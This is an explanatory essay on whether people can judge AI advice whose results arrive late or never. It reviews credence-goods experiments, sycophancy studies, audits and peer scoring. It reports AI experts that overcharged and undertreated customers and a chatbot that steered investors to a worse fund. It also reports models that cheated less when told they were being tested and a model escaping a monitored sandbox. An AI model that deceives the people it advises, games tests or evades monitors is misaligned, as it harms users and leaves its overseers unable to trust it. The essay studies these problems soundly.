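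Advice to turn something down has the same problem. If an AI system persuades a user to refuse a job in another city, she learns how her old job goes, but not how the new one would have gone. *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives a more extreme example, in which a brilliant marketer chooses a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote her time to making paperclips. Looking back, she sees nothing wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing her with the people she would have become after seeing other advertisements, nearly all of whom would dislike the result. Nobody can observe this comparison group, so the AI system would have to predict what those people would think, and its overseers would have to trust the prediction.

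### Pooling the results of millions of users

One objection to this argument is that one AI system may advise millions of people and keep a record of every conversation, whereas a dentist sees a few thousand patients. Taken together, those records might reveal harm that no single user could notice.

This is a good objection for scattered harm. No doctor will advise 43,000 people with sore knees, but a widely used AI system could do so in weeks. It also gives similar advice to similar people. The advice of 1,000 doctors would vary, and the harm done by the worst of them would disappear in the average. So if somebody collects the right data, bad advice to take the painkiller could be easier to detect when it comes from an AI system than when it comes from doctors.

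The conversations record what the system advised but not what happened to the user afterward, so researchers have to ask users, and many will not answer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with artificial characters. Of the 1,182 people who completed the first survey, only 439, or 37 percent, completed the second about a year later. At that rate, the painkiller study would have to start with about 115,000 people in each group to finish with 43,000.

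Missing answers can also hide the harm altogether. If people who took the painkiller and had a bleed were five-sixths as likely to reply as everyone else, the rate among those who replied would be 1.0 percent, the same as without the advice. The companionship study used a statistical correction for this kind of selective dropout, but such corrections depend on assumptions about who leaves and why.

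Researchers can keep better records with enough effort. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week randomized trial of a nutrition chatbot in which participants recorded their meals every day. Automated checks flagged missing or implausible entries each morning, and participants who had fallen behind received reminders in the afternoon and evening. Participants also earned a gift voucher every week. A company is unlikely to do all this for millions of users over thirty years. For stomach bleeds, linking conversations to hospital records might be more practical, if users and the law allowed it.

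Researchers also need a comparison group, however large the sample. Suppose that 3 percent of people over 65 have a bleed each year, compared with 0.5 percent of younger people. The overall rate will be 1.0 percent in a group where 20 percent are over 65, and 1.2 percent where 28 percent are. This is the same difference as in the example, even though nobody has taken a painkiller. With ten million users, the difference would be highly significant, but it would be due entirely to age rather than the advice. Researchers can adjust for known differences such as age, but people who ask an AI system about their knees may also differ from other people in ways that nobody has recorded.

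Random assignment can reveal benefits that individual users cannot see. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial with students, the AI program seemed to protect users against a decline in some positive moods. A student whose mood stayed the same would have had no reason to credit the program. The benefit was visible only because the researchers could compare the two groups over time. An AI company that gives every user the same advice cannot make such a comparison. It could run similar trials by giving different advice to randomly chosen users, at least where experts honestly disagree about which advice is better.

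Pooling results helps much less in judging the pension plan. Savers who follow the same plan in the same years face the same markets, so their results rise and fall together. If the correlation between any two savers' results is *c*, the average result of *n* savers is only as reliable as that of *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*c*] independent savers. With a correlation of just 0.1, the average for a million savers is about as reliable as the average for ten independent ones. The savers also all retire in 2056, so pooling their results doesn't give an answer any sooner than following one of them would.

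Pooling doesn't help when nobody observes the result. A million homeowners who strengthened their foundations and still have sound houses provide no more evidence than one, because each house would probably be sound whether or not the work was necessary. The missing evidence could come only from people who ignored the advice, like the patients who refuse an operation in the model by Fong and colleagues, so a system that everybody trusts produces none. If enough homeowners leave their cracks alone and somebody records what happens, the unseen result becomes a scattered one, and pooling helps again.

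Even useful data may never reach users. The company that runs the system holds the conversations and could be the first to learn of a harm, as General Motors was with its ignition switches. The AI company would then have to decide whether to publish findings that could damage its reputation.

### Code and proofs

AI systems also do a lot of work whose quality becomes clear within seconds. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei argues that AI is easiest to train on tasks with an agreed right answer that people can check quickly, in large numbers and with little error. It also helps if they can rank solutions from better to worse. A programming problem with a thorough set of tests meets most of these conditions. So does a mathematical proof written in a formal language, because a program can check every step. Wei's example at the other extreme is a diet of only bison and broccoli,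 which takes a moment to propose but would take years to test.

A developer who has an AI system write a thousand programs can test them all that afternoon, while the same system is still in use. Each program passes or fails separately. If the tests are good, the chance of finding a mistake is close to one, so a track record is worth having. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith is accordingly most optimistic about handing over alignment research that people can evaluate by experiment or by formal methods.

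Even code resembles a credence good in some ways. Tests show that a program does what the tests check, but a customer can use a program for years without learning that it is insecure. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that it is the theorem the client needed.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes current AI systems as prone to sloppy work and to overselling what they have done. It draws on the impressions of one user and some acquaintances. That user often gives the systems very difficult tasks and tasks that are not trivial to check, and thinks this makes the problems both more common and more visible. These impressions don't show how much worse the systems do when checking is hard, and measuring that accurately would require a way to check the work.

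## Experiments with AI as the expert, 2022 to 2026

Researchers in a laboratory know the right answer, so they can test how participants treat AI advice that participants can't check. *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022) tested whether 1,263 people would notice that the algorithm advising them was poor.

In each of 16 rounds, participants had 60 seconds to guess how many blue dots an image contained. The images had between 942 and 3,084 dots, too many to count in that time. Participants made a guess, saw an algorithm's estimate and then guessed again. They earned more for closer guesses. The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas near the edges and scaled up the result. Its estimates were consistently far too low because the dots were denser in the middle.

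Most of the people who saw only the algorithm's estimates could not tell how good the estimates were. A second group also saw which areas the algorithm had counted and read an explanation of how it worked. They followed its advice less, but their guesses got worse. A third group saw the estimates and learned the correct number after every round, and their guesses improved. A fourth group received both the explanation and the correct numbers, and did no better than people who received neither.

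The harm from the explanation is uncertain. A later version of the study, in the thesis *Of Discussions, Beliefs, and Algorithms* (Biermann, 2024), found that much of the harm came from a few absurdly low guesses, and concluded only that the explanation did not help. That conclusion seems plausible, because someone who learns that an estimate is too low still doesn't know by how much.

Participants may have benefited from seeing the answers because they learned that the algorithm was poor, or because they learned roughly how many dots to expect and could ignore the algorithm altogether. The algorithm beat participants' own guesses in 14 of the 16 rounds when they had neither kind of help, but their guesses beat the algorithm in 14 of the 16 when they saw the answers.

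Another 302 people received the explanation and the answers, but every other image had evenly spread dots, for which the algorithm was accurate. They followed its advice more closely in those rounds. People can therefore learn when to trust an imperfect adviser if they find out the truth within a minute of each decision, but the woman saving for her retirement cannot find out that quickly.

### Human and AI experts in the same game

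Unlike the algorithm in the dot experiment, the AI experts in Erlei's *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) had a reason to mislead. They were copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, playing the credence goods game of Dulleck and colleagues. Each market lasted one round, so no expert had a track record.

When AI systems played both customer and expert, every customer visited an expert if there was liability, and none did otherwise. Human customers were more trusting. With neither liability nor verifiability, 66 percent visited a human expert, but only 44 to 50 percent visited an AI expert instructed to maximize its owner's earnings.

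The customers who avoided the AI experts were right, because those experts always supplied the cheap treatment and charged the high price. Only 15 to 20 percent of human experts chose to overcharge. Groups of four customers earned an average total of 7.4 with human experts and between −0.8 and 3.6 with AI experts, depending on the examples given to the AI. They would have earned 6.4 by not visiting an expert at all. Under liability, about 78 percent of customers visited an expert, whether the expert was human or AI.

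One version of the AI was given 300 decisions by earlier human customers, along with the prices they had faced. Under verifiability it charged equal mark-up prices of 4 and 8, which earned it 2 from either treatment, and 67 percent of customers came, the same share as visited human experts. It then undertreated everyone with a serious problem, even though undertreating earned it no more.

Erlei also let human experts hand their pricing and treatment decisions to the AI, and most did. These experts were anonymous, so they had no reputation for competence to lose. Experts outside the laboratory may be more reluctant. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024) notes that an expert who relies on an algorithm cannot show her own competence and may even seem to lack it.

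Even more experts delegated when they could choose the AI's objective. The two most popular objectives were maximizing the expert's own payoff and maximizing the combined payoff of expert and customer. About a fifth of those who delegated chose fairness between expert and customer.

With neither liability nor verifiability, telling customers which objective each expert had chosen raised the share who visited an expert from 66 to 80 percent, and the market's income from 52 to 74 percent of the maximum. While the objectives were secret, 53 percent of customers chose a selfish AI, which had the lowest prices. That share fell to 11 percent once customers could see the objectives, and the share choosing an AI that maximized the combined payoff rose from 20 to 58 percent.

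So disclosure can help customers who will never learn how their treatment turned out, because they can judge the expert by its aims. But Erlei guaranteed that the disclosed objective was the real one, and the experts chose it without knowing that customers might see it. A company could announce one objective and give its system another, and it would have a reason to, because experts earned the most when their AI had a selfish objective and customers didn't know.

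A well-meant objective also doesn't guarantee honesty. In the markets with AI on both sides, an AI expert instructed to maximize the combined payoff overcharged 92 percent of the time under liability. This was consistent with its instructions, since overcharging doesn't change the combined payoff.

### Sixteen rounds with GPT-5.1

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tested whether AI customers could discipline AI experts over time. It simulated the 16-round markets of Dulleck and colleagues with four experts and four customers, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In half of the markets, experts kept the same label throughout so that customers could recognize them, while in the other half the labels changed every round. As in the human experiment, each customer saw only its own dealings.

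Erlei and Meub instructed some experts to care only about their own payoff, some only about fairness, and some only about the combined payoff. They gave the rest no objective. They ran 15 markets for each combination of conditions.

Prices were too high at first, and almost no customers came when experts were selfish or had no objective. Within a few rounds, experts cut their prices and most customers entered, but these experts still planned to undertreat and overcharge almost everyone. AI customers looked mainly at the price and did not infer from it what experts had an incentive to do. An expert with any customers typically had about three of the four customers, compared with one or two in the human experiment.

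With neither liability nor verifiability, making experts identifiable cut customers' total income over 16 rounds from 160 to 55 when the experts were selfish, but raised it from 103 to 184 when the experts had no stated objective. The four customers would have earned 102 in total by never entering the market.

Much of both differences seems to be luck. It is possible to work out how many problems the experts solved from the averages that Erlei and Meub publish. With selfish experts whom customers could not recognize, 67 percent of customers entered in an average round and paid 3.95 each, and the average income of all customers was 2.50. If *x* is the share of treated problems that the experts solved, then

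2.50 = 0.67 × (10*x* − 3.95) + 0.33 × 1.6,

which gives an *x* of 69 percent. The same calculation for selfish experts whom customers could recognize gives 48 percent. But selfish experts undertreated every serious problem in both kinds of market, so they solved only the minor ones. Customers who couldn't recognize the experts must therefore have had far more minor problems, although the two kinds were supposed to be equally common.

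The table shows the same calculation for experts with no stated objective. The last column is an estimate of what customers would have earned if exactly half of their problems had been serious, with prices, participation and the rate of undertreatment unchanged.

| Experts' objective | Recognizable | Serious problems undertreated | Problems solved | Customers' total income | Estimate with half serious |
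|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | No | 100% | 69% | 160 | 79 |
| Selfish | Yes | 100% | 48% | 55 | 67 |
| None stated | No | Nearly 100% | 63% | 103 | 41 |
| None stated | Yes | 87% | 77% | 184 | 71 |

The estimates are rough, because customers might have chosen differently with better or worse luck. They suggest that reputation barely changed how selfish experts behaved and made experts without an objective slightly more honest. In all four cases, customers would have done better to avoid the experts.

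Under verifiability, experts and customers together earned more in total when experts were recognizable, whether the experts were selfish (201 instead of 158) or had no stated objective (242 instead of 129). Most of this difference also disappears after the same correction, because experts undertreated nearly every serious problem and the markets with recognizable experts again had a different mix of problems.

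The experts' instructions mattered much more than reputation. With neither rule, experts told to care about fairness or the combined payoff undertreated only 2 to 6 percent of serious problems. The mix of problems cannot explain that difference. Experts that maximized the combined payoff charged so little that they lost money, which a real business could not do for long.

These better-behaved experts planned to overtreat more often when customers could recognize them, by about 22 percentage points for fair experts and 11 for those maximizing the combined payoff. One possible reason, as in the human markets where undertreatment fell and overtreatment rose, is that an overtreated customer sees that her problem is solved. But when the treatment was visible, fair experts overtreated more if customers could not recognize them, so the pattern is not reliable.

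These results come from one model, GPT-5.1, which played both the experts and the customers and which OpenAI has since superseded. A different model, or a person supervising the purchases, might notice bad treatment sooner. A sentence in the instructions gave the experts their motives, so their behavior may be better evidence of how well GPT-5.1 follows instructions than of what a company's system would do.

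The customers in the simulations, like the human players, saw their payoffs immediately and still went back to experts who had undertreated them. Many users of AI advice don't see their payoffs immediately, and the simulations did not include payoffs that arrive years later or never.

### A chatbot with something to sell

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), researchers at the University of Bayreuth, tested in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* whether people could resist an AI adviser that promoted the wrong investment. The experiment had 3,700 participants, including some who played advisers or banks. Investors first decided how much of 100 units of income to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary share index but charged different fees.

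One fund took 2 units from every payment and 9 percent of the final value, and the other took 6 units and 3 percent. Before any gains or losses on the index, somebody who invested 100 units each time would keep 98 × 0.91, or 89.2 units, of each payment in the first fund and 94 × 0.97, or 91.2, in the second. Gains and losses multiply both numbers equally, so the second fund was always better for this investor, while the first was always better for anyone investing less than about 67 units at a time.

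This is a good model of a financial choice whose quality stays hidden. Choosing the wrong fund would cost the investor in the example about 2 percent, while the index rose by 30 percent or fell by 10 percent each period. She would never notice the loss unless she worked out what the other fund would have paid.

The chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, had instructions to promote one fund, chosen at random. The model could have given good advice. When the researchers asked it neutrally, it picked the better fund 99 percent of the time. Other investors talked to human advisers, who earned a commission if the investor chose the fund they were promoting. Without advice, 64 percent of investors chose the better fund. The table shows how many did so with advice.

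| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Person without special training | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

The chatbot was more persuasive than untrained people in both directions. It may also have been more persuasive than the professionals, but that comparison is less certain because only 200 investors talked to a professional. The chatbot also misled investors who could have managed by themselves. Among those who put in at least 67 units, 88 percent found the better fund without advice, but only 48 percent did when the neutrally presented chatbot promoted the other one.

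Investors who used the bank's chatbot were warned that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice, but the warning made no measurable difference. Disclosure may have worked better in Erlei's experiment because customers learned each AI's exact objective and could go to a different expert. The Bayreuth investors had only one adviser and did not know which fund would earn the bank its bonus, so the warning gave them little to act on.

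Investors also rated their satisfaction with the advice from 1 to 5. The neutrally presented chatbot scored an average of 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. The second score is still good, even though the advice led most people to choose the worse fund. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low ratings could prompt a company or regulator to examine a chatbot's advice. This might work with thousands of ratings and a similar, honest chatbot for comparison, but a single investor could learn very little from a difference of a third of a point.

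### What users reward

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened other signals that limited flattery. Trials with a small number of users had looked favorable, although some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off.

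Sycophancy is a tendency to flatter people and agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading AI models approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when users described deception or something illegal. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

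Participants nevertheless liked the sycophantic answers. A 2025 version of the paper reports that in one of the experiments, which used imagined conflicts, sycophancy raised the rated quality of the answer by 0.63 points, trust in the AI by about half a point, and participants' stated likelihood of using it again by 0.82 points. Participants also became more convinced that they had been in the right, by 2.1 points, and less inclined to make amends, by 1.3 points.

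A user who does not apologize because the AI took her side will not find out how an apology would have gone, just as a user who refuses a job on its advice will not find out how the job would have gone. The other person in the dispute might have told her, but is not part of the conversation and does not rate the answer.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that users do not always reward flattery. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest, how much to give to someone else and how to revise a probability. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

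The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and the more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely. Yet talking to the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their first leaning on average, and they became more accurate on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot gave enough useful information to outweigh its flattery. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the chatbot would push people further in the direction they were leaning.

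Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, although the evidence for that is weaker.

The two studies may be compatible, because they made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with one that was instructed not to be. They themselves compared an ordinary chatbot, which was already somewhat sycophantic, with a more flattering one. Users may like flattery only up to a point, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models are already close to the level people like best. The topics also differed. Someone describing a quarrel may want support, while someone trying to earn money in an experiment has more use for information.

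If this explanation is right, user ratings would discourage a developer from making its chatbot much more flattering, but wouldn't encourage the developer to remove the flattery that users enjoy. Users can also recognize gross flattery by reading the answer, as many did with GPT-4o, whereas they can't recognize a bad fund recommendation that way.

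## Checking advice without waiting for its results, 2004 to 2026

A customer who must judge advice before seeing its results can mix in questions whose answers she already knows, compare the expert with other experts, pay to check a recommendation, or hold the expert liable for harm. An overseer can also do these things for her. Each method partly makes up for the missing track record but requires something that customers of a credence good often lack.

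### Hidden questions with known answers

Undercover customers are one kind of hidden test. Suppose an overseer mixes tests like this into an expert's ordinary work and pays for them like any other customer. Let *g* be what the expert gains by cheating on one case, *a* the share of cases that are tests, and *F* the penalty for cheating on a test. Each cheat brings in *g* and costs *aF* on average, so the expert gains nothing by cheating if

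*aF* ≥ *g*, or, rearranged, *a* ≥ *g*/*F*.

If cheating gains 4 and the penalty is 40, at least one case in ten must be a test. With a penalty of 400, one in a hundred is enough.

The earlier condition for reputation had the same form, but here the overseer sets both the chance of detection and the penalty, and customers don't need to learn anything.

Large penalties have limits, because experts cannot lose more than they have and tests can be wrong. Suppose tests detect 90 percent of cheating but also wrongly flag 5 percent of honest work. Only the difference between these rates deters cheating, so with a penalty of 40, the share of cases tested has to rise to 4/(0.85 × 40), or about 12 percent. An honest expert then loses about 0.24 per case to mistaken penalties. A penalty of 400 with a tenth as many tests costs an honest expert the same on average, but a single mistaken penalty then takes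 400 at once and may bankrupt them.

An AI system has no money to lose, but its developer does, and the developer can also apply the penalty during training. If a misleading answer earns 4 extra points from evaluators who don't notice the problem, checking one answer in ten and deducting 40 points for each misleading one found cancels the gain on average.

Tests can reveal more about an AI system than about a human expert because the results for one copy of the system apply to every copy, while testing one dentist reveals little about other dentists. If the system gives bad advice on one question in a hundred, a test of 300 randomly chosen questions has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one failure.

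### Whether good conduct carries over

An overseer cannot test an expert with a question about the next thirty years of share prices, because nobody knows the answer. The overseer has to hope that an expert who is honest on checkable questions is also honest on those that can't be checked.

The audit condition supports this hope only if the expert cannot tell the two kinds of question apart. A self-interested expert will cheat whenever the chance that the case in front of it is a test, given everything it can see, is below *g*/*F*. Penalties for cheating on programming problems, which could easily be tests, therefore do not make a thirty-year forecast more honest, because the expert can tell that the forecast is not a test.

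Honesty could still carry over as a habit, as it may have for the laboratory sellers who never cheated. But a system may instead have learned to give the answers its checkers accept, like the "human simulator" in the diamond vault example.

Overseers can narrow the gap by disguising the tests. For example, they can give a medical question to evaluators who know no medicine, while specialists hold the answer. They could also ask for a pension plan based only on what people knew in 1996 and compare it with what happened later, although the system may have been trained on more recent text that shows which shares did well.

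There is some evidence that good conduct on tests can carry over to real use. OpenAI built tests from failures it had observed in real use, and found that improving a model on those tests led to safer behavior in production. However, the tests closely resembled the real work, and OpenAI could see what the model did there, so the finding provides little evidence about advice whose quality nobody can observe.

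Test results can also make a system look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

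In a small experiment, one model did cheat less when its instructions mentioned a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 7 percent of runs when the instructions began with a line saying that the task measured agents' behavior, and in 34 percent without that line. The line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 53 percent of runs with it and 57 percent without it.

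Fable 5.2 cheated on hardly any of the other tasks designed to tempt it, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. An expert that cheated less when it thought it might be tested would behave the same way. However, peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it "very tentative".

### Systems that suspect a test

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research.

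That figure does not show that the model can tell tests from real use, because it might suspect a test just as often in real use. Suppose 20 percent of an expert's cases are tests and, as before, the expert cheats when the chance of a test is below 10 percent. The table shows what happens if the expert suspects it is being tested in 96 percent of tests and in various shares of real cases.

| Suspicious in real cases | Chance of a test when suspicious | Chance of a test when not suspicious | Real customers cheated |
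|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 20% | 20% | None |
| 50% | 32% | 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 71% | 1% | 90% |

In the first row, the expert learns nothing from its suspicion and stays honest throughout. In the last row, it passes 96 percent of its tests but cheats nine in ten real customers. The rate of suspicion during tests is the same in every row, so an overseer also needs to know how often the expert is suspicious in real use.

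Souly, Kirk and colleagues make the same distinction in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). If the task itself makes a model suspicious, it will do so in real use too. The suspicion can also be mistaken. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that real people were part of a simulation.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a language model called Beam said it suspected a test during safety tests and during real conversations. The rates were about the same, except in tests of whether users could talk Beam out of its safeguards. The report adds that a model can be aware of a test without saying so.

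Other research suggests that models have some ability to distinguish tests from real use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading models distinguished records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied simple classifiers to the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one real prompt, a classifier would correctly identify the test prompt more than 70 percent of the time. The information is therefore present in all six models, but this does not prove that it affects what they do.

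Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company's reviewers examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during safety audits and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that information, readers cannot correct the audit results for the effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess one model because it voiced suspicion so often.

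An overseer can avoid the problem by examining a random sample of real work afterward, since a real case contains nothing artificial to notice. This requires somebody who can recognize bad work when they examine it, which may be possible when the work is a computer program but not when it is a pension plan.

Even then, the checks can miss a lot. In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. With the weakest protections, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The version tested had its safeguards turned off, and the 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which it refused to try. If checks expose only half of all cheating, an overseer needs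 twice as many checks as if they exposed all of it.

### Scoring experts against one another

When nobody knows the right answer, an overseer can still compare experts' answers. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) proposed rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. Rewarding the majority view instead would teach experts to guess what others will say.

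Suppose 100 financial advisers say whether a fund suits a 35-year-old, and also predict how the others will answer. If 40 percent say no but the average prediction was 25 percent, each "no" scores the logarithm of 40/25, or 0.47. Each "yes" scores the logarithm of 60/75, or −0.22, although it is the majority answer. (The method uses a geometric average of the predictions, and a second score rewards accurate predictions.)

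This encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An adviser who doubts the fund expects doubt to be more common than her colleagues predict, so she expects "no" to score well. Prelec proved that truthful answers maximize the expected score even for people who believe they are in the minority.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method by asking people whether they recognized brand names and scientific terms, a third of them invented. The scores heavily penalized claims to recognize invented items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. The researchers could establish this only because they knew which items were invented, so their check on peer scoring itself relied on hidden questions with known answers.

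In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004; journal version 2005), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser found a way to do without the predictions. Their system works out what each report implies about the next person's report and pays the reporter according to how accurate that forecast is.

For example, suppose half of all wall cracks are dangerous, and inspectors see warning signs in 80 percent of dangerous cracks and 20 percent of harmless ones. An inspector who sees signs can expect a second inspector to see them 68 percent of the time. Under a common scoring rule, 1 minus the squared error of the forecast, the first inspector earns 0.90 if the second report agrees and 0.54 if it doesn't. The first inspector therefore earns 0.78 on average by reporting honestly and 0.65 by lying, as long as the second inspector is honest.

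But if both inspectors call every crack dangerous without looking, they always agree and earn 0.90 each. Honesty is an equilibrium in this system, but so is this useless strategy, and here it earns them more. The overseer must also know the percentages in advance, which Prelec's method does not require.

Researchers have recently applied peer scoring to language models, giving a model credit when its answers help predict the answers of other models. When the models were much more capable than the one judging them, these scores were a better guide to their honesty than the judge's direct assessment. The method is promising for overseers who know less than the systems they supervise.

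The method is less promising when the systems make the same mistakes, as copies of one model or models trained on similar text may. Two systems that can predict what people will believe could both give that answer instead of the true one. Even if every system gives its best estimate, they may all be wrong about the pension plan.

### The greedy doctor

Kirchner's *The Greedy Doctor Problem* (2021) explores how experts can exploit agreement. A rich patient with no medical knowledge hires a doctor who cares only about money. The doctor can tell whether the patient is ill, but the patient sees only the diagnosis. The doctor will always report illness if paid for finding it, and will always say the patient is healthy if paid for good news. A flat fee gives the doctor no reason to examine the patient.

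The patient might hire two doctors and pay them only when they agree, but then both can be paid for giving the same diagnosis every time. Kirchner changes the payments so that the first doctor earns a fee only when both say "healthy", and the second only when both say "ill". Now neither can earn anything unless the other sometimes gives up a fee. If the patient is ill half the time, the possibilities include the following:

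| What the doctors do | First doctor earns a fee | Second doctor earns a fee | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report the truth | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Both report the opposite | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Both alternate between "healthy" and "ill" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Each tosses a coin | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Both always say "healthy" | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The doctors earn more by coordinating than by guessing at random, and one way to coordinate is to use the patient's true condition. But the first three rows pay the same, so the doctors earn no more by reporting the truth than by reporting its opposite or following a fixed schedule.

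Kirchner tried the scheme with simple learning programs as doctors. Without constraints, they failed to cooperate, and each gave the same diagnosis every time. When Kirchner forced them to give both diagnoses equally often, they learned to agree, but in about half the cases they agreed on the opposite of the truth.

Separating the doctors might not stop them from coordinating. Each can infer the other's diagnosis from whether a fee arrives, so they could use the payments to send messages. Doctors who are similar enough might coordinate without communicating, which is a particular concern with copies of an AI system.

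In another version, a detective tries to predict each diagnosis from the previous ones, and the patient pays the doctor only when the prediction is wrong. A doctor whose diagnoses follow a regular pattern loses money, so a doctor with no other source of randomness does best by letting the diagnoses follow the patient's unpredictable condition. The simulated doctors' diagnoses did follow the condition, but half of the doctors again reported the opposite of the truth. A real doctor could toss a coin instead, and a computer can get random numbers from the electronic noise in a camera with its lens cap on.

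Kirchner republished the post in 2022 and noted that the puzzle closely resembles the diamond in the vault. A few cases with known answers would quickly expose doctors who always reported the opposite of the truth, but not doctors who told the truth in the cases people could check and coordinated on something else in the rest.

One reader of the original post suggested paying the doctor as long as the patient lives, with a small deduction for each diagnosis of illness and a large one for a missed illness that shows up later. The reader acknowledged that this favors overtreatment when the doctor is unsure. The scheme also depends on eventually seeing the result, which peer scoring was meant to avoid.

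### Paying to check a recommendation

Customers can also investigate a recommendation themselves, increasingly with the help of AI. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) shows that when there is only one expert, customers need not gain more as checking gets easier.

In the model, the expert posts prices, examines the customer's problem and recommends a treatment. If she accepts, he has to solve the problem, but she cannot see which treatment he uses. Before accepting, she can buy information about how serious the problem is, and more accurate information costs more. In Kim's numerical example, a quarter of problems are major. Solving a major problem is worth 5 to her and costs him 4, while solving a minor one is worth 3 to her and costs him 1.

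If checking is impossible, the expert charges the full 5 for treating a major problem and 3 for a minor one. The customer keeps him from calling minor problems major by refusing half of all expensive recommendations at random. The expert then earns 2 if he tells the truth about a minor problem. If he lies, he earns 4 half the time, which also averages 2. He therefore has no reason to lie, but half of all major problems go untreated and the customer gains nothing.

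If checking is free, the expert cannot get away with a lie, so every problem gets the right treatment. But he still charges the full 5 and 3, so the customer again gains nothing and he keeps all the benefit of her free information.

She gains only when checking costs something but not too much. At a price of 5, even a correct expensive recommendation gives her no benefit, so she would not pay to check it. The expert would then lose sales to the random refusals again. To avoid this, he lowers the price enough to make checking worthwhile, and she keeps part of the reduction.

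| Cost of checking | Price for a major problem | Expert's average profit | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 5 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Moderate | A little below 5 | Between 1.625 and 1.75 | Above 0 |
| Prohibitive | 5 | 1.625 | 0 |

When the unit cost of information is 0.1, for example, the expert charges about 4.83 for a major problem. He also lies about some minor problems, because here too customers would stop checking an expert who never lied.

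The customer's gain is small, reaching only about 0.05 in the example, or roughly 3 percent of the 1.75 that perfectly honest treatment would create. The result also depends on the expert having no rivals, since competing experts might have to pass on more of the benefit of free checking. Kim leaves competition for future work. He is still optimistic about AI tools because he expects them to make checking affordable but not perfect or free, which would help both customers and experts.

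For the AI advice discussed earlier, the more serious limitation is that some questions can't be settled by buying a test. A homeowner can pay an engineer to examine the crack in her wall, but the saver can't buy an accurate forecast of share prices in 2056. The saver is like Kim's customer when checking is impossible, except that Kim's expert still has to solve the problem.

### Liability for AI advice

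Real liability law, unlike liability in the standard credence goods game, makes somebody pay for harm after it has happened, so the person harmed must know she was harmed and be able to connect the harm to the product.

EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French news report, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it is not at fault. The directive does not cover lost money. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, which makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes.

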